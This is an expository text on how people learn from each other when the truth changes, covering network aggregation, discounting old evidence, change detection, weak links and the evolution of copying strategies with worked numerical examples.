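The general theorems of Dasaratha and colleagues depend on the same trade-off. Dasaratha and colleagues measure what a person learns from others by her *aggregation error*, the error variance of her best estimate of yesterday's θ from her neighbours' reports alone. If she has d neighbours, this error can't fall below a constant divided by d, the same rate at which averaging d independent signals would reduce it. The question is whether an equilibrium comes close to this rate.

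The positive result is for large random networks in which people belong to a limited number of types, such as growers in different valleys, and the chance that two people are linked depends only on their types. Signal diversity requires that everyone has a chance of being linked to some type whose members have at least two different signal precisions. If this condition holds, then with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of people n grows, the network has an equilibrium in which everybody's aggregation error is at most a constant divided by n. This is the best possible rate because the number of neighbours grows in proportion to n.

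In a complete network, the proof is the calculation with groups A and B. In other networks, people have different old information because they have different neighbours. The proof has to show that people of the same type still have nearly the same old information. They do because, in a large random network, the number of two-step paths between two people depends almost entirely on their types.

Two negative results cover identical signals. In the first, if a person's neighbours all see the same people and memory lasts one period, the aggregation error stays above some positive number no matter how large the network is, as in the crowd with an error variance of 0.555. In the second, the network can have any shape and people can see estimates from any fixed number of past periods. Aggregation errors might then vanish as the number of neighbours grows, but more slowly than with diverse signals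 for a share of people that does not shrink to zero. People in different positions mix old and new information differently, which partly makes up for the lack of signal diversity. But if most people are learning well, their estimates are nearly alike, and cancelling the old information takes ever larger weights, as in the example with 22 and −21.

This gives an organisation a reason to let people specialise. If its members have to track two independent quantities and are all equally good at both, they may follow neither very well. If half are better at one and half at the other, each quantity has a precise group and an imprecise group, so everyone can follow both.

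### Calculations on real village networks

The theorems are about networks that grow without limit. To see what happens in networks of realistic size, Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, in *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State Online Appendix*, computed equilibria for 43 villages in rural India whose social networks other researchers had mapped. The villages have 212 members on average, with about 19 links per member. They invented the signals and the drifting quantity, setting ρ = 0.9.

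When all signals have an error variance of 2, the aggregation error averages 0.555 over the villages. (This is the error about yesterday's θ, and it matches the earlier figure for the error about today's θ only by coincidence.) When a random half of each village instead gets worse signals, with a variance of 3, and the other half gets better ones, with a variance of 1.5, the average precision stays the same but the aggregation error falls to 0.470.

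The shape of the network mattered far less than the diversity of signals. With identical signals, the standard deviation between villages was only 0.013, and introducing diversity had an effect 6.5 times as large. The authors conclude that this much diversity helps learning far more than a very favourable network does. Even an unlimited number of neighbours would have helped less, since the equations used above give 0.484 for a very large complete network with identical signals and the same ρ.

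A little diversity has almost no effect in networks of this size, but raising the worse variance from 2 to 3 has about half the effect of the most extreme diversity.

The benefit also looks smaller when measured by how well villagers know the present. Before the change, with an aggregation error of 0.555, a villager's own estimate has an error variance of about 0.84. Afterwards, it is about 0.72 for those with better signals and 0.95 for those with worse ones, or 0.83 on average. Villagers learn clearly more from each other, but most of that gain only makes up for the accuracy lost by spreading signal quality unevenly, and half the village ends up with less accurate estimates than before. The exercise therefore supports the claim that diversity helps people extract recent information from their neighbours, but not that a village should want some of its members to be badly informed.

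### Who has influence?

Signal quality also determines whose signals influence the network most. Dasaratha and colleagues define a person's social influence as the total weight of her current signal in everyone's later estimates. If her signal is one unit too high, her social influence is the total amount this adds to those estimates.

In the version of DeGroot's model used for comparison, where the truth is fixed, a person's influence is proportional to the precision of her signal and to her number of neighbours. When the truth changes, the number of neighbours matters about as much as before. In simulated networks of 40 people, influence stayed within about 10 per cent of strict proportionality. Precision matters much more than it does when the truth is fixed. When half of the people had signals with an error variance of 1 and the other half had signals with a variance of 2, the first half's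 signals were twice as precise, but their influence was about six times as great.

The difference comes from the age of the information. A better signal makes a person's estimate more accurate and leads her to rely more on that signal, which is new to everyone else. More neighbours also make her estimate more accurate, but she then relies more on what they said, which is older and may already have reached others.

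Influence can even be negative, as it was for the people with worse signals when the variances were 1 and 4. The growers in group B have a negative total effect on later estimates because others subtract their estimates. If one of them gets a signal that is too high, she raises her own estimate and lowers everyone else's in the next period.

### What people need to know about each other

A newcomer can subtract group B's estimates three times only if she knows how much more heavily B's members rely on old information. The results so far assume that she knows exactly how her neighbours' errors are correlated.

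Suppose she doesn't know that they are correlated at all. Dasaratha and colleagues call people naive if they believe that each neighbour simply reports her own signal. A naive grower who sees very many estimates thinks their average gives her yesterday's demand exactly. If her signal has variance 1, she therefore puts a weight of one half on that average and thinks her error variance is 0.5. The next table gives the actual error variance of a grower with such a signal in a very large complete network.

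| | All signals have variance 1 | Half of the others have variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growers who know the correlations | 0.555 | 0.500 |
| Naive growers | 0.583 | 0.612 |

When all signals are alike, the loss from not knowing the correlations is only 5 per cent. With diverse signals it rises to 22 per cent, because diversity helps growers who know the correlations and harms those who don't. A naive grower treats group B as somewhat less reliable and gives what they say a smaller positive weight, when the weight should be negative.

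More generally, nobody's aggregation error can approach zero if people use only positive weights and all rely on others to some minimum degree. Every estimate then contains some old information with a positive sign, and no average of such estimates can remove it. The second condition is needed because a group of people who ignored everyone else and reported only their own signals would give observers all they need, though the group would learn nothing from others. When the truth is fixed, simple averaging can work very well in large groups because old information is as good as new.

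A newcomer can learn the correlations without understanding the network. If she has records of both groups' past estimates and of actual demand, she can find the weights of 4 and −3 by ordinary regression. Moderate mistakes do limited harm. For example, if group B's signals have a variance of 1.5 and she still uses 4 and −3, her estimate of last period's demand is 80 per cent the right value and 20 per cent the value from the period before. The error variance is then 0.04, still far below 0.247.

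Shared errors are more dangerous. The model assumes that signal errors are independent, so they cancel out in a large group. Suppose instead that everyone in group A reads the same market report, which adds a common error with variance 0.1 to their signals. The combination 4A − 3B puts a total weight of 2 on group A's average signal, so the common error adds 0.4 to the error variance, however large the group. A newcomer who didn't know about the report would have done better to ignore group B and copy group A's average, which has an error variance of about 0.28.

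## What helps a group notice a change sooner?

The crop growers knew how fast demand drifts, so they could work out how much weight to give an old signal. People who pool opinions often don't know how fast the truth changes. If they give last year's evidence as much weight as today's, they notice changes late, and the obvious remedy is to discount evidence as it ages. How people are connected can also matter. In some networks, nobody gets evidence of a change until somebody happens to try the other option.

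### The cost of never forgetting

Suppose a diner gets a new signal about the two restaurants every evening and remembers all her old ones. She keeps a score in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds that A is better. Independent signals multiply the odds, so their effects on the score add up. If her signals are right 60 per cent of the time, a signal for A multiplies the odds by 1.5 and adds 0.405 to her score, and a signal for B subtracts 0.405. She goes to A when the score is positive. While A is better, the score rises by an average of d = 0.081 per evening, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.397.

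A has been better for 100 evenings, and now B becomes better. If the diner has simply added up her signals, her score is about 100d. It now falls by d per evening, so it takes about another 100 evenings to get back to zero, and her opinion is wrong until then. If A had been better for longer, this delay would be longer too.

If she instead cuts the old score by 10 per cent before adding each new signal, the score levels off at 10d, where the cut cancels the gain. After n evenings with B better, it averages

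10d × (2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1),

which passes zero when 0.9ⁿ falls to one half. This takes about 7 evenings, even if A had been better for years.

But discounting also makes the score noisier relative to its average. After 100 evenings without discounting, the average score is 100d and its standard deviation is 10σ. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 10d/σ, and it keeps growing for as long as A stays better. With the discount, the average is 10d and the standard deviation is σ/√(1 − 0.81), or about 2.3σ, so the ratio is about 4.4d/σ and does not improve with more evenings. For this diner, the discount raises the chance of a wrong choice at the end of the 100 evenings from about 2 per cent to about 19 per cent.

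For a discount of δ per period, the steady ratio is √((2 − δ)/δ) × d/σ. The next table assumes a normally distributed score. Its second and third columns also assume a long stable period before the change, and the last assumes that a different restaurant becomes the better one every 100 evenings.

| Discount per evening | Evenings until the average score reverses | Wrong choices in a long stable period | Wrong choices overall with regular changes |
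|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 27% | 29% |
| 10% | 7 | 19% | 24% |
| 5% | 14 | 10% | 24% |
| 2% | 34 | 2% | 34% |
| 1% | 69 | 0.2% | 42% |

The best discount here is between 5 and 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, the diner would do better to follow the day's signal alone, which is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If she never discounts, she ends up wrong about half the time, because her score then depends on which restaurant has been better for more evenings.

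The ageing rule from the earlier sections is also a discount, but it discounts confident beliefs more. With ε = 0.01, one period of ageing takes a belief of 0.6 to 0.598, removing 2 per cent of its log-odds, and a belief of 0.999 to 0.989, removing 35 per cent. A one per cent chance of change matters much more to someone who is almost certain than to someone who is already unsure. A fixed discount removes the same percentage from both beliefs. Its advantage is that people can apply it without knowing ε, although someone still has to choose δ.

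### A network that discounts

Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2020), in *Adaptive Social Learning*, apply a fixed discount to a whole network. They intend the rule both as a model of how opinions form and as a design for engineered systems such as robot swarms. In their simulation, ten agents exchange beliefs about whether tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy. The data point to sun for 200 periods and then to rain. Under the standard rule, which never discounts, an agent sticks with sunny until about period 350, then switches to cloudy, and reaches the correct answer, rainy, only around period 550. With a discount, the agent switches almost immediately.

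Each period has two steps. An agent first combines its old belief in each hypothesis with the likelihood of its new data, meaning the probability of those data if the hypothesis is true:

intermediate belief ∝ (old belief)^(1 − δ) × (likelihood of the new data)^δ.

It then averages the logarithms of its own and its neighbours' intermediate beliefs, using fixed weights, and rescales the result so that its beliefs add up to 1. With two hypotheses, the steps together give

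new log-odds = weighted average over neighbours of [(1 − δ) × old log-odds + δ × new evidence].

Bordignon and colleagues call δ the step-size. New evidence had a weight of 1 in the diner's score, instead of δ. This only multiplies every log-odds by the same number, so people make the same choices but report different levels of confidence. As δ gets smaller, their confidence grows towards certainty in the diner's version, but stays moderate when the weight is δ.

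Bordignon and colleagues prove the trade-off for any number of hypotheses. In a long stable period, each agent's probability of error settles at a positive level that shrinks like

e^(−Φ/δ)

as δ gets smaller, where Φ depends on how informative the data are and on the network's weights. The time needed to adapt to a change grows like 1/δ. Halving δ therefore doubles the adaptation time and, roughly speaking, squares the error probability. The formula describes only how fast errors shrink, not how common they are. Two agents whose error rates differ by a factor of a hundred can have the same Φ.

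Past beliefs have little effect on the adaptation time. An agent more strongly convinced of the wrong hypothesis needs longer, but the extra time grows only with the logarithm of that conviction. Discounting old evidence also limits how much conviction can build up during a stable period, so a long period of agreement doesn't make the next change harder to notice.

A group that pools its evidence can forget faster than a single person can and still be just as accurate. Bordignon and colleagues show that if N agents have equally good, independent data and their weights are balanced, Φ is N times as large as for one agent, while the adaptation time stays about the same. Suppose ten diners with 60 per cent signals share their scores equally every evening and discount by 10 per cent. The noise in the average signal is smaller by a factor of √10, so each diner is wrong about 0.2 per cent of the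 time in a stable period, compared with 19 per cent for one diner alone. A lone diner could match the group's accuracy only by discounting about 1 per cent per evening, and she would then need 66 evenings to reverse her opinion instead of 7.

The members don't even need to be able to find the answer alone. In one simulation, again with ten agents and three hypotheses, three agents can't tell the first hypothesis from the second, three can't tell the second from the third, and four can't tell the first from the third. They still learn the truth together because, for every wrong hypothesis, some agent has evidence against it.

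*Doubly Adaptive Social Learning* (2025) extends the approach to a rule with several adaptation parameters. In its simulations, smaller parameter values again slow the reaction to a change but greatly reduce the steady error, so the trade-off remains.

The shape of the network hardly affects the adaptation time when δ is small, because differences between neighbours fade quickly compared with the time it takes to forget old evidence. But the model makes two favourable assumptions, that everybody keeps receiving new data about all the hypotheses and that they pass on their full beliefs instead of only their choices.

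### Raising the alarm from other people's choices

In engineering, *quickest detection* is the task of announcing a change as soon as possible without too many false alarms. In the classical version, the observer sees the evidence directly, and the best rule is to raise the alarm as soon as the probability of a change exceeds a threshold. Krishnamurthy (2010), in *Quickest Detection with Social Learning*, studies the case where the observer sees only the choices of people who are learning from each other.

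He proves that the observer's expected cost is always higher in this case, because choices contain at most as much information as the underlying evidence, and usually less. The best rule also takes a different form, generally with several thresholds. In the numerical example in *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014), the observer should wait when the probability of a change is within a certain range, but raise the alarm when it is somewhat lower.

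We can reproduce this with the restaurants. A starts out better, and in each period B permanently becomes the better one with probability 0.05. The editor of a restaurant guide watches the diners to decide when to announce the change. As in that example, her penalty is 1.05 for each period of delay after the change and 3 for a false alarm. The diners have signals with α = 0.8 and see all earlier choices, so they are in a cascade on A when their public belief in B is below 0.2. Finding the decision with the lowest expected penalty at each belief gives the following results.

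| Editor's belief that B has taken over | Public belief in B when the next diner chooses | Does the next choice reveal a signal? | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | No | Wait |
| 15% | 19.3% | No | Raise the alarm |
| 16% | 20.2% | Yes | Wait |
| 20% | 24.0% | Yes | Raise the alarm |

When the editor believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the change has happened, waiting is unlikely to do much harm and makes a false alarm less likely. At 15 per cent, waiting another period has a higher expected harm, and the editor would learn nothing from the next diner, who goes to A whatever her signal. At 16 per cent, the next diner follows her signal. There is a 68 per cent chance that she goes to A, which would lower the editor's belief to 6 per cent and probably prevent a false alarm. At 20 per cent, this information is no longer worth the delay.

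The value of waiting depends on whether the next person's choice will reveal anything, and that can change more than once as the belief rises. This complication doesn't arise when the observer sees the evidence directly, because every period is then informative. Krishnamurthy gives conditions under which a single threshold is still optimal when the observer sees only choices.

*Dynamics of Social Networks* (2022) suggests that a human observer might well ignore all this and use one threshold. In the restaurant example, this mistake would do little harm, since an alarm at 16 per cent leaves the editor only about 1 per cent worse off than waiting.

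### Reviews of a product that changes

Diners who leave reviews tell later diners both where they ate and how the meal was. In *Social Learning in non-stationary environments*, Boursier, Perchet and Scarsini (2020) study a product whose quality occasionally changes, for example after a new owner takes over. Customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews and buy if they expect to be better off. Buyers then post a review that depends on the quality, their own taste and chance. Nobody has private information about the quality before buying, so customers can learn about it only from reviews, not from others' decisions to buy.

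Boursier and colleagues measure the loss compared with customers who always know the current quality. If quality never changes, the total loss stays below a fixed amount no matter how many customers arrive. If it changes with probability at most ε per period, the total loss over T periods is at most proportional to

ε × ln(2/ε) × T,

and they show that no general bound can be of a smaller order. Customers who learned the true quality one period late would also lose an amount proportional to εT, so having to infer the quality from reviews adds only the logarithm.

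To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose quality is either high or low, changes with probability ε, and each review is right 80 per cent of the time. After a long good spell, careful readers still give low quality a probability of about ε, because it may have just changed. When quality drops, they therefore start with odds of about 1/ε to 1 against low quality, and each review shifts the log-odds by 0.83 on average. They need about 6 reviews to notice the drop if ε = 0.01, and about 11 if ε = 0.0001. Changes are a hundred times as rare in the second case, but readers take only twice as long to notice them, so they are misinformed about 6 per cent of the time in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second.

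In the model of Levy and colleagues, by contrast, the crowd was wrong about a quarter of the time, no matter how rare the changes were, because people had to pay to check. A buyer checks the quality by using the product, even if she bought it only because everyone else did, and she passes on the result in a review, which is free in the model.

Readers who ignore the possibility of change lose far more. Boursier and colleagues show that their loss can be proportional to T, a fixed share of all purchases, even when changes are rare. These readers become so sure of the old quality that it takes a very long time to convince them of the new one. For readers who allow for change but know only an upper limit on ε, a similar guarantee holds, although it is weaker if the limit is much too high.

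Many people seem to discount old reviews. Boursier and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of a thousand consumers in which 48 per cent said they only pay attention to reviews from the past two weeks. A two-week cutoff discards a lot of useful evidence about a restaurant that changes hands every ten years, but it may be reasonable for a product that is updated often.

The guarantee also depends on a steady supply of reviews. Boursier and colleagues assume that some customers will buy the product however bad its reputation, because they particularly like it or don't mind its faults. Without these customers, a run of bad reviews could stop everyone from buying, and nobody would find out if the product improved. They also consider only sudden changes and leave slow drift for future work.

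### Why close-knit groups can get stuck

*Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2024) focuses on the lack of evidence about actions nobody takes. In its model, people choose between two actions and have no private signals. They find out which action is better only when they see somebody's payoff from each. If everyone in town eats at restaurant A, nobody learns how good restaurant B has become.

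People with *strong links* see each other's actions and payoffs at all times. As soon as two of them choose differently, both know which choice is better, and the news spreads to everyone they are connected to through strong links. They all then make the better choice, say A. As this evidence ages, their belief that A is still better falls towards one half but never below it, so nobody has a reason to switch to B. New evidence comes only from a mistake, such as a diner walking into B by accident.

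This makes the long-run accuracy easy to calculate. As before, let ε be the rate at which the state flips, which is the same as redrawing the state with a fair coin at rate 2ε. Let m be the rate of mistakes in the whole town. Looking back from any moment, the most recent of these events was a mistake with probability m/(2ε + m), and the town is then on the better action. Otherwise it was a redraw, and the town is right with probability one half. The average is

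½ + m / [2(2ε + m)].

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that no network with only strong links can exceed this limit. If the state flips every 100 periods on average and someone makes a mistake every 1,000, people are right about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The trap therefore occurs only when the state changes much faster than people make mistakes, whatever its absolute rate of change. In the same example, accuracy rises to 75 per cent with a mistake every 50 periods and to 92 per cent with one every 10. In a large town where people often try things at random, the trap would disappear.

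Pressure to conform can make things worse. In the model, people may also get an extra payoff for each strongly linked neighbour who makes the same choice. A small enough payoff changes nothing, but if agreeing with all one's neighbours is worth more than making the better choice, nobody ever switches, and accuracy is exactly one half.

### How slow links preserve dissent

Acemoglu and colleagues propose combining strong links with *weak links*, an idea they take from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. A weak link passes on information only now and then, like gossip between acquaintances. When it does, each of the two people learns what the other is doing and how well it is working. The link then can't be used again for a while.

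The best arrangement in the model is a kind of star. Most people belong to a large core with strong links between them, and many isolated people around it each have a single weak link to someone in the core. The proof covers the limiting case in which mistakes are extremely rare and used links become available again either almost at once or almost never.

Suppose the core eats at A, and some of the outsiders eat at B. When B becomes better, the core doesn't notice until one of its members hears from an outsider at B. Then the whole core moves there. The outsiders still at A are now the dissenters, and they will alert the core when A becomes better again. The outsiders don't need to be well informed, as long as some of them are always doing something different from the core.

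As long as such dissent exists, we can reuse the formula for the core's accuracy by replacing the rate of mistakes with the rate of contacts between people who disagree. If the state flips every 100 periods and there is one such contact every 5 periods, the core is right about 95 per cent of the time. Acemoglu and colleagues show that average accuracy approaches 100 per cent in the ideal case, where there are very many outsiders but they are still a tiny share of the population.

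Diversity plays a different role here than in the growers' networks, where Dasaratha and colleagues found that people learn more from neighbours whose signals differ in precision. In this case people differ in what they do, and those differences are the only source of evidence.

If there are many outsiders, each hears from the core so rarely that she is right only about half the time. When outsiders make up 1 per cent of the population, this lowers average accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but they bear the entire loss while the core gets the benefit. The model treats the network as fixed, so it doesn't explain why anyone would remain an outsider. A person who could choose would want a strong link to the core, and if everyone got one, the town would again be slow to notice a change.

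Dissent also declines with repeated contact. After a change, the first contact with an outsider corrects the core, and each later contact persuades an outsider who still takes the old action to join the majority. With one contact every 5 periods and a change every 100, there are about twenty contacts per change, so about nineteen outsiders switch each time. If there are only a hundred outsiders, a few unusually long stable periods could leave everybody in agreement, and the town would then need someone to make a mistake before it could notice a change. The resting period after each contact slows this process, because outsiders who have just switched can keep their new choice for a while even after the core has changed its own.

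The links must therefore be neither too fast nor too slow. If they are too slow, the core spends a long time on the wrong action after each change, but if they are too fast, agreement becomes complete and the core may not notice the next change at all. Acemoglu and colleagues derive an upper bound on accuracy which implies that, when mistakes are rare, even a small chance of reaching full agreement between changes substantially lowers accuracy. If redraws of the state are twenty times as frequent as mistakes, that chance must be well below one in twenty to avoid this.

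Weak links help when they bring in information from people the group wouldn't otherwise hear from. Acemoglu and colleagues show that simply replacing strong links with weak ones lowers accuracy in a town of two people. The two still end up in agreement, and when one makes a mistake, the other hears about it later.

Some evidence from real networks suggests that moderately weak ties are useful. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn data by Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in which weaker ties were better at helping people find jobs, but only up to a point. That fits the idea of an intermediate speed, but finding a job is different from tracking a changing state, and the study doesn't test whether weak ties help a group notice a change.

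The model also leaves little room for deliberate experiments. A diner who expects to eat out for years might try B tonight just to see how good it is, and her neighbours would learn from it too. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their results to people who care about the future, but not too much. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and the reward for conforming is small enough that the group can still adapt, their proof requires people to give their next decision less than a third of the weight of the current one. They note that this limit can be close to 1 when conformity matters more, but then nobody ever changes their action. The proof therefore doesn't show that a close-knit group of patient people would get stuck.

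## When does copying others pay in a changing environment?

In the close-knit town that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, people missed changes because nobody tried the other restaurant. Anthropologists and biologists study a similar problem over many generations. They define culture as behaviour that individuals learn from each other, and they ask how many copiers a population can sustain if somebody has to find out what works. The individuals in their models mostly follow fixed strategies rather than weigh evidence, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common because their users have more offspring.

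### Copying spreads until it no longer pays

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that the capacity for culture can evolve by natural selection without helping, on average, those who have it. Many researchers in the 1980s had believed this was impossible. Rogers imagined a species, the snerdwump, in which copying evolves and leaves everybody exactly as well off as before.

Snerdwumps can learn in two ways. Learners investigate the environment themselves, as a rat does when it tries an unfamiliar food and risks being poisoned. Copiers adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. The environment has two states. Behaviour that matches the current state brings a benefit b, and mismatched behaviour does equal harm. In each generation, there is a chance u that the state is redrawn with a fair coin. Half of these redraws leave the state unchanged, so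 u is twice the switching probability ε. After a redraw, all older behaviour is as likely to do harm as good, so its average benefit is zero. In many later models, a change makes all old behaviour useless, which leads to the same calculation.

Suppose that the benefit is 1, learning costs 0.2, copying is free and u is 0.05. A learner always earns 0.8. A copier's payoff depends on how long ago somebody last learned the behaviour she copies. If a share p of the population copies, that was one generation ago with probability 1 − p, two generations ago with probability p(1 − p), and so on. The behaviour is still useful after τ generations with probability 0.95^τ. Adding up all the cases gives

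copier's payoff = 0.95(1 − p) / (1 − 0.95p).

| Share of copiers | Payoff of a copier | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 53% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 79% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The first copiers do very well because nearly everyone they could copy has just investigated. They have more offspring than learners, so copying spreads and the information in circulation gets older. It stops spreading when copiers also earn 0.8, which happens at p = 0.15/0.19, or about 79 per cent. The average payoff is then 0.8, the same as if nobody had ever copied anyone. Later researchers call this Rogers's paradox. (Levy and colleagues found the same equality for diners who see one earlier choice.)

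The average payoff is highest when 53 per cent of the population copies, but the population doesn't stay there because a copier still earns 0.10 more than a learner. Each additional copier avoids the burden of learning, but makes the information slightly older for everyone who copies later.

The result doesn't depend on the details of copying. A learner earns 0.8 whatever others do, so if learners and copiers coexist in the long run, copiers must earn 0.8 too. If old behaviour kept some of its value after a change, more snerdwumps would copy, but the average payoff would still be 0.8 as long as a population made up only of copiers earned less than that.

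The rate of change affects how many copy, but not how well they do. At u = 0.01, 96 per cent copy, and at u = 0.1, 56 per cent do. At u = 0.2 or above, copying disappears. The share with up-to-date information rises from 81 per cent at u = 0.01 to 84 per cent at 0.05 and 89 per cent at 0.1, so behaviour follows the environment more closely when it changes faster. Rogers suggests this might explain why simple evolutionary models that ignore culture predicted well which foods Aché foragers in Paraguay chose. Food availability may change too quickly for tradition to be useful. Hunting techniques are easier to copy and go out of date slowly, so they might fit the environment less well. He advises some scepticism about these applications because the model is so simple.

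### Choosing whom to copy, and when

Rogers thought human culture clearly helped people spread over the world, so he reasoned that his model must lack whatever makes culture useful. He listed several omissions: in the model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, nobody improves on what she has copied, and the decision to copy doesn't depend on how good the available information is.

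In this model, copying successful individuals doesn't raise average earnings. Suppose each copier looks at two members of the previous generation and copies the one who is doing better. New information then spreads much faster after a change, so copiers can manage with fewer learners. With the same numbers as before, copying spreads until only about 2 per cent still learn for themselves, and everyone again earns 0.8. Selective copying helps each copier, but the fall in the number of learners cancels the gain for the population.

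Copying selectively can work better. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1995 that copying raises average success if it makes learning itself easier or more accurate, but not if it only lets some individuals avoid learning. Suppose that learning reduces an individual's success by 0.05 in half of all cases and by 0.35 in the other half, so the average reduction is still 0.2. Everyone learns when the reduction is small and copies when it is large. Half the population then learns in each generation, which keeps the information current enough for copiers to have an average success of 0.90. Learners have 0.95, so the overall average is about 0.93. Nobody would do better by always copying or always learning, so the arrangement is stable.

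### Copying first and checking afterwards

A *critical* social learner copies first and investigates only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) added this strategy to Rogers's model.

Suppose that everyone uses it, with the original cost of 0.2, and that failures are obvious and harmless. In a generation without a change, everyone copies useful behaviour and earns 1. After a change, every copy fails, so everyone investigates and earns 0.8. The average is

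0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99.

This is much better than 0.8, because the population bears the burden of learning only when there is something new to learn. A pure copier in this population would get 0.95, since she wouldn't notice that her behaviour had stopped working.

Enquist and colleagues find that critical learning always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. Critical learning also resists invasion by other strategies unless copies are very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying takes much more effort than individual learning.

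In a population where everyone checks whether a copy works, a critical learner does better than a pure copier only if checking reduces its payoff by less than 0.04. If the reduction is 0.1, the population settles at about 37 per cent critical learners and 63 per cent pure copiers, and everyone has a payoff of 0.875. The average is still higher than in Rogers's model, but pure copiers are again relying on other people's efforts. If the reduction is 0.16 or more, critical learning no longer raises the average.

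Some failures also take a long time to notice. A spoiled meal is obvious, but a farmer may need years to find out that a traditional planting date no longer suits the climate. Critical learning is therefore a more convincing explanation for customs whose failures are noticed quickly.

Individuals can also do the reverse, investigating first and copying only if that fails. *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* calls them "conditional" learners and compares them with critical learners. In the example above, investigation always succeeds, so a conditional learner would never copy. The paper also places individuals in a spatial environment, where even pure copying raises average success in some circumstances.

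### A tournament of learning strategies

Theorists can solve only models that contain a few simple strategies. To explore many more, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues ran a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000 and received 104 entries (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010).

Each simulated individual could use 100 behaviours with different payoffs. Most payoffs were low and a few were very high, and each could change in any round with some probability. In every round, an individual made one of three moves:

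- Innovate revealed a randomly chosen new behaviour and its exact payoff.
- Observe revealed a behaviour that somebody else was using, with possible errors in both the behaviour and its payoff.
- Exploit used a known behaviour and was the only move that earned anything.

Individuals therefore earned nothing in a round they spent on either kind of learning. Each individual had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and those with higher average lifetime payoffs were more likely to leave offspring, who usually inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last 2,500 of 10,000 rounds. Entries first competed two at a time, and the ten best then competed together under many different conditions.

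The winning strategy, discountmachine, used Observe almost every time it learned, as did the runner-up. Neither the organisers nor their expert committee had expected this. Innovating took no longer than observing and gave more reliable information, so a good strategy seemed to need both. When Rendell and colleagues changed discountmachine so that it could only innovate, it came last among the ten finalists. In a direct contest between the two versions, the innovating one established itself only when payoffs had about a 50 per cent chance of changing each round.

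Copying worked because individuals who know several behaviours normally use the best one, so observers saw behaviours that had already been selected. If the tournament's payoffs are scaled so that a random behaviour averages 1, the better of two averages 1.5 and the best of three averages 1.83. An observer gets the benefit of this selection without trying the worse behaviours. When Rendell and colleagues removed the selection in further simulations, copying did poorly. With the selection, copying was worthwhile even though 53 per cent of Observe moves in the first stage revealed nothing new, mostly because the observer already knew the behaviour.

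Good strategies spent little time learning and did most of it just after average payoffs had fallen, a sign that the environment had changed. Discountmachine also estimated whether another round of learning would raise future payoffs enough to make up for the lost round of exploiting.

The two best strategies gave old information less weight. If an individual learned i rounds ago that a behaviour had payoff w, and she estimates the chance of change per round as p and the average payoff of all behaviours as m, the expected payoff now is

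w(1 − p)^i + m[1 − (1 − p)^i].

For example, a payoff of 10 seen 20 rounds ago counts as only 4.9 now if the average is 2 and payoffs change with probability 0.05. This applies the ageing rule for beliefs to payoffs. Discountmachine was the only finalist that discounted old social information more heavily when it estimated that the environment was changing quickly.

When Rendell and colleagues ran each finalist alone, in a population where everyone used it, the strategies that had placed higher in the tournament tended to earn lower average payoffs. The most successful copiers depended on others to introduce new behaviour. On their own, they had to rely on copying errors, which occasionally produced a behaviour nobody had used before. When Rendell and colleagues removed these errors, populations made up only of copiers did badly, although discountmachine still won when other strategies were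 present to innovate.

This supports Rogers's point that copying can spread without benefiting the population. But a simple mixture of copiers and learners isn't inevitable, since strategies that almost never innovated won across a wide range of conditions. More copying went with slightly higher average payoffs among the finalists, but with much lower ones among the poorly performing strategies, so how people copy matters as well as how much. Rendell and colleagues note that individuals in the tournament couldn't recognise or talk to each other, and call for experiments on whether people use similar strategies.

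### When changes are rare but large

Copiers in Rogers's model never completely replace learners, because the environment changes often enough to make copying harmful from time to time. In *The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse*, Whitehead and Richerson (2009) simulate environments in which most of the variation comes from large, slow swings, a pattern called red noise. During a long stable period, learners keep working for information that copiers get without that effort, and natural selection can eliminate the learners. When the environment then changes, few or no individuals can find out what works now, and the population may shrink or die out.

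Conformist copying makes this more likely. A conformist prefers whatever is most common, instead of copying a person at random. Suppose that 4 per cent of a very large population are learners, as in Rogers's model with u = 0.01, and that the environment has just changed and will now stay the same. The next table compares three ways in which the other 96 per cent might copy.

| What copiers do | When most of the population uses the new behaviour |
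|---|---|
| Copy one random person | 17th generation |
| Look at two people and copy the more successful one | 5th generation |
| Look at three people and copy the majority | Never |

Conformists who sample three people almost never see two with the new behaviour, so the new behaviour's share stays just under 5 per cent. In this example, conformists can abandon the old behaviour only if more than one in nine individuals learn for themselves. When changes are rare, selection pushes the share of people who learn for themselves far below one in nine.

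In Whitehead and Richerson's simulations, copying is less likely to take over completely if individual learning reduces fitness only slightly, the population is large, or individuals copy their parents instead of the general population. Once copying has taken over, extinction is likely unless individuals prefer to copy successful individuals. This preference can save the population after a large environmental change, because a useful new behaviour spreads quickly even if very few individuals have it. In Rogers's model, the same preference only reduced the number of learners and left average fitness unchanged.

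Whitehead and Richerson write that their scenario broadly fits some historical collapses. Jones (2009), in *Conformists may kill civilizations*, names the Maya of southern Mexico and the Norse settlers in Greenland as possible cases. The fit is weak evidence that conformity destroyed these two societies, since they may also have suffered from deforestation, over-hunting or overpopulation. A simulation can show only that conformity could destroy a population.

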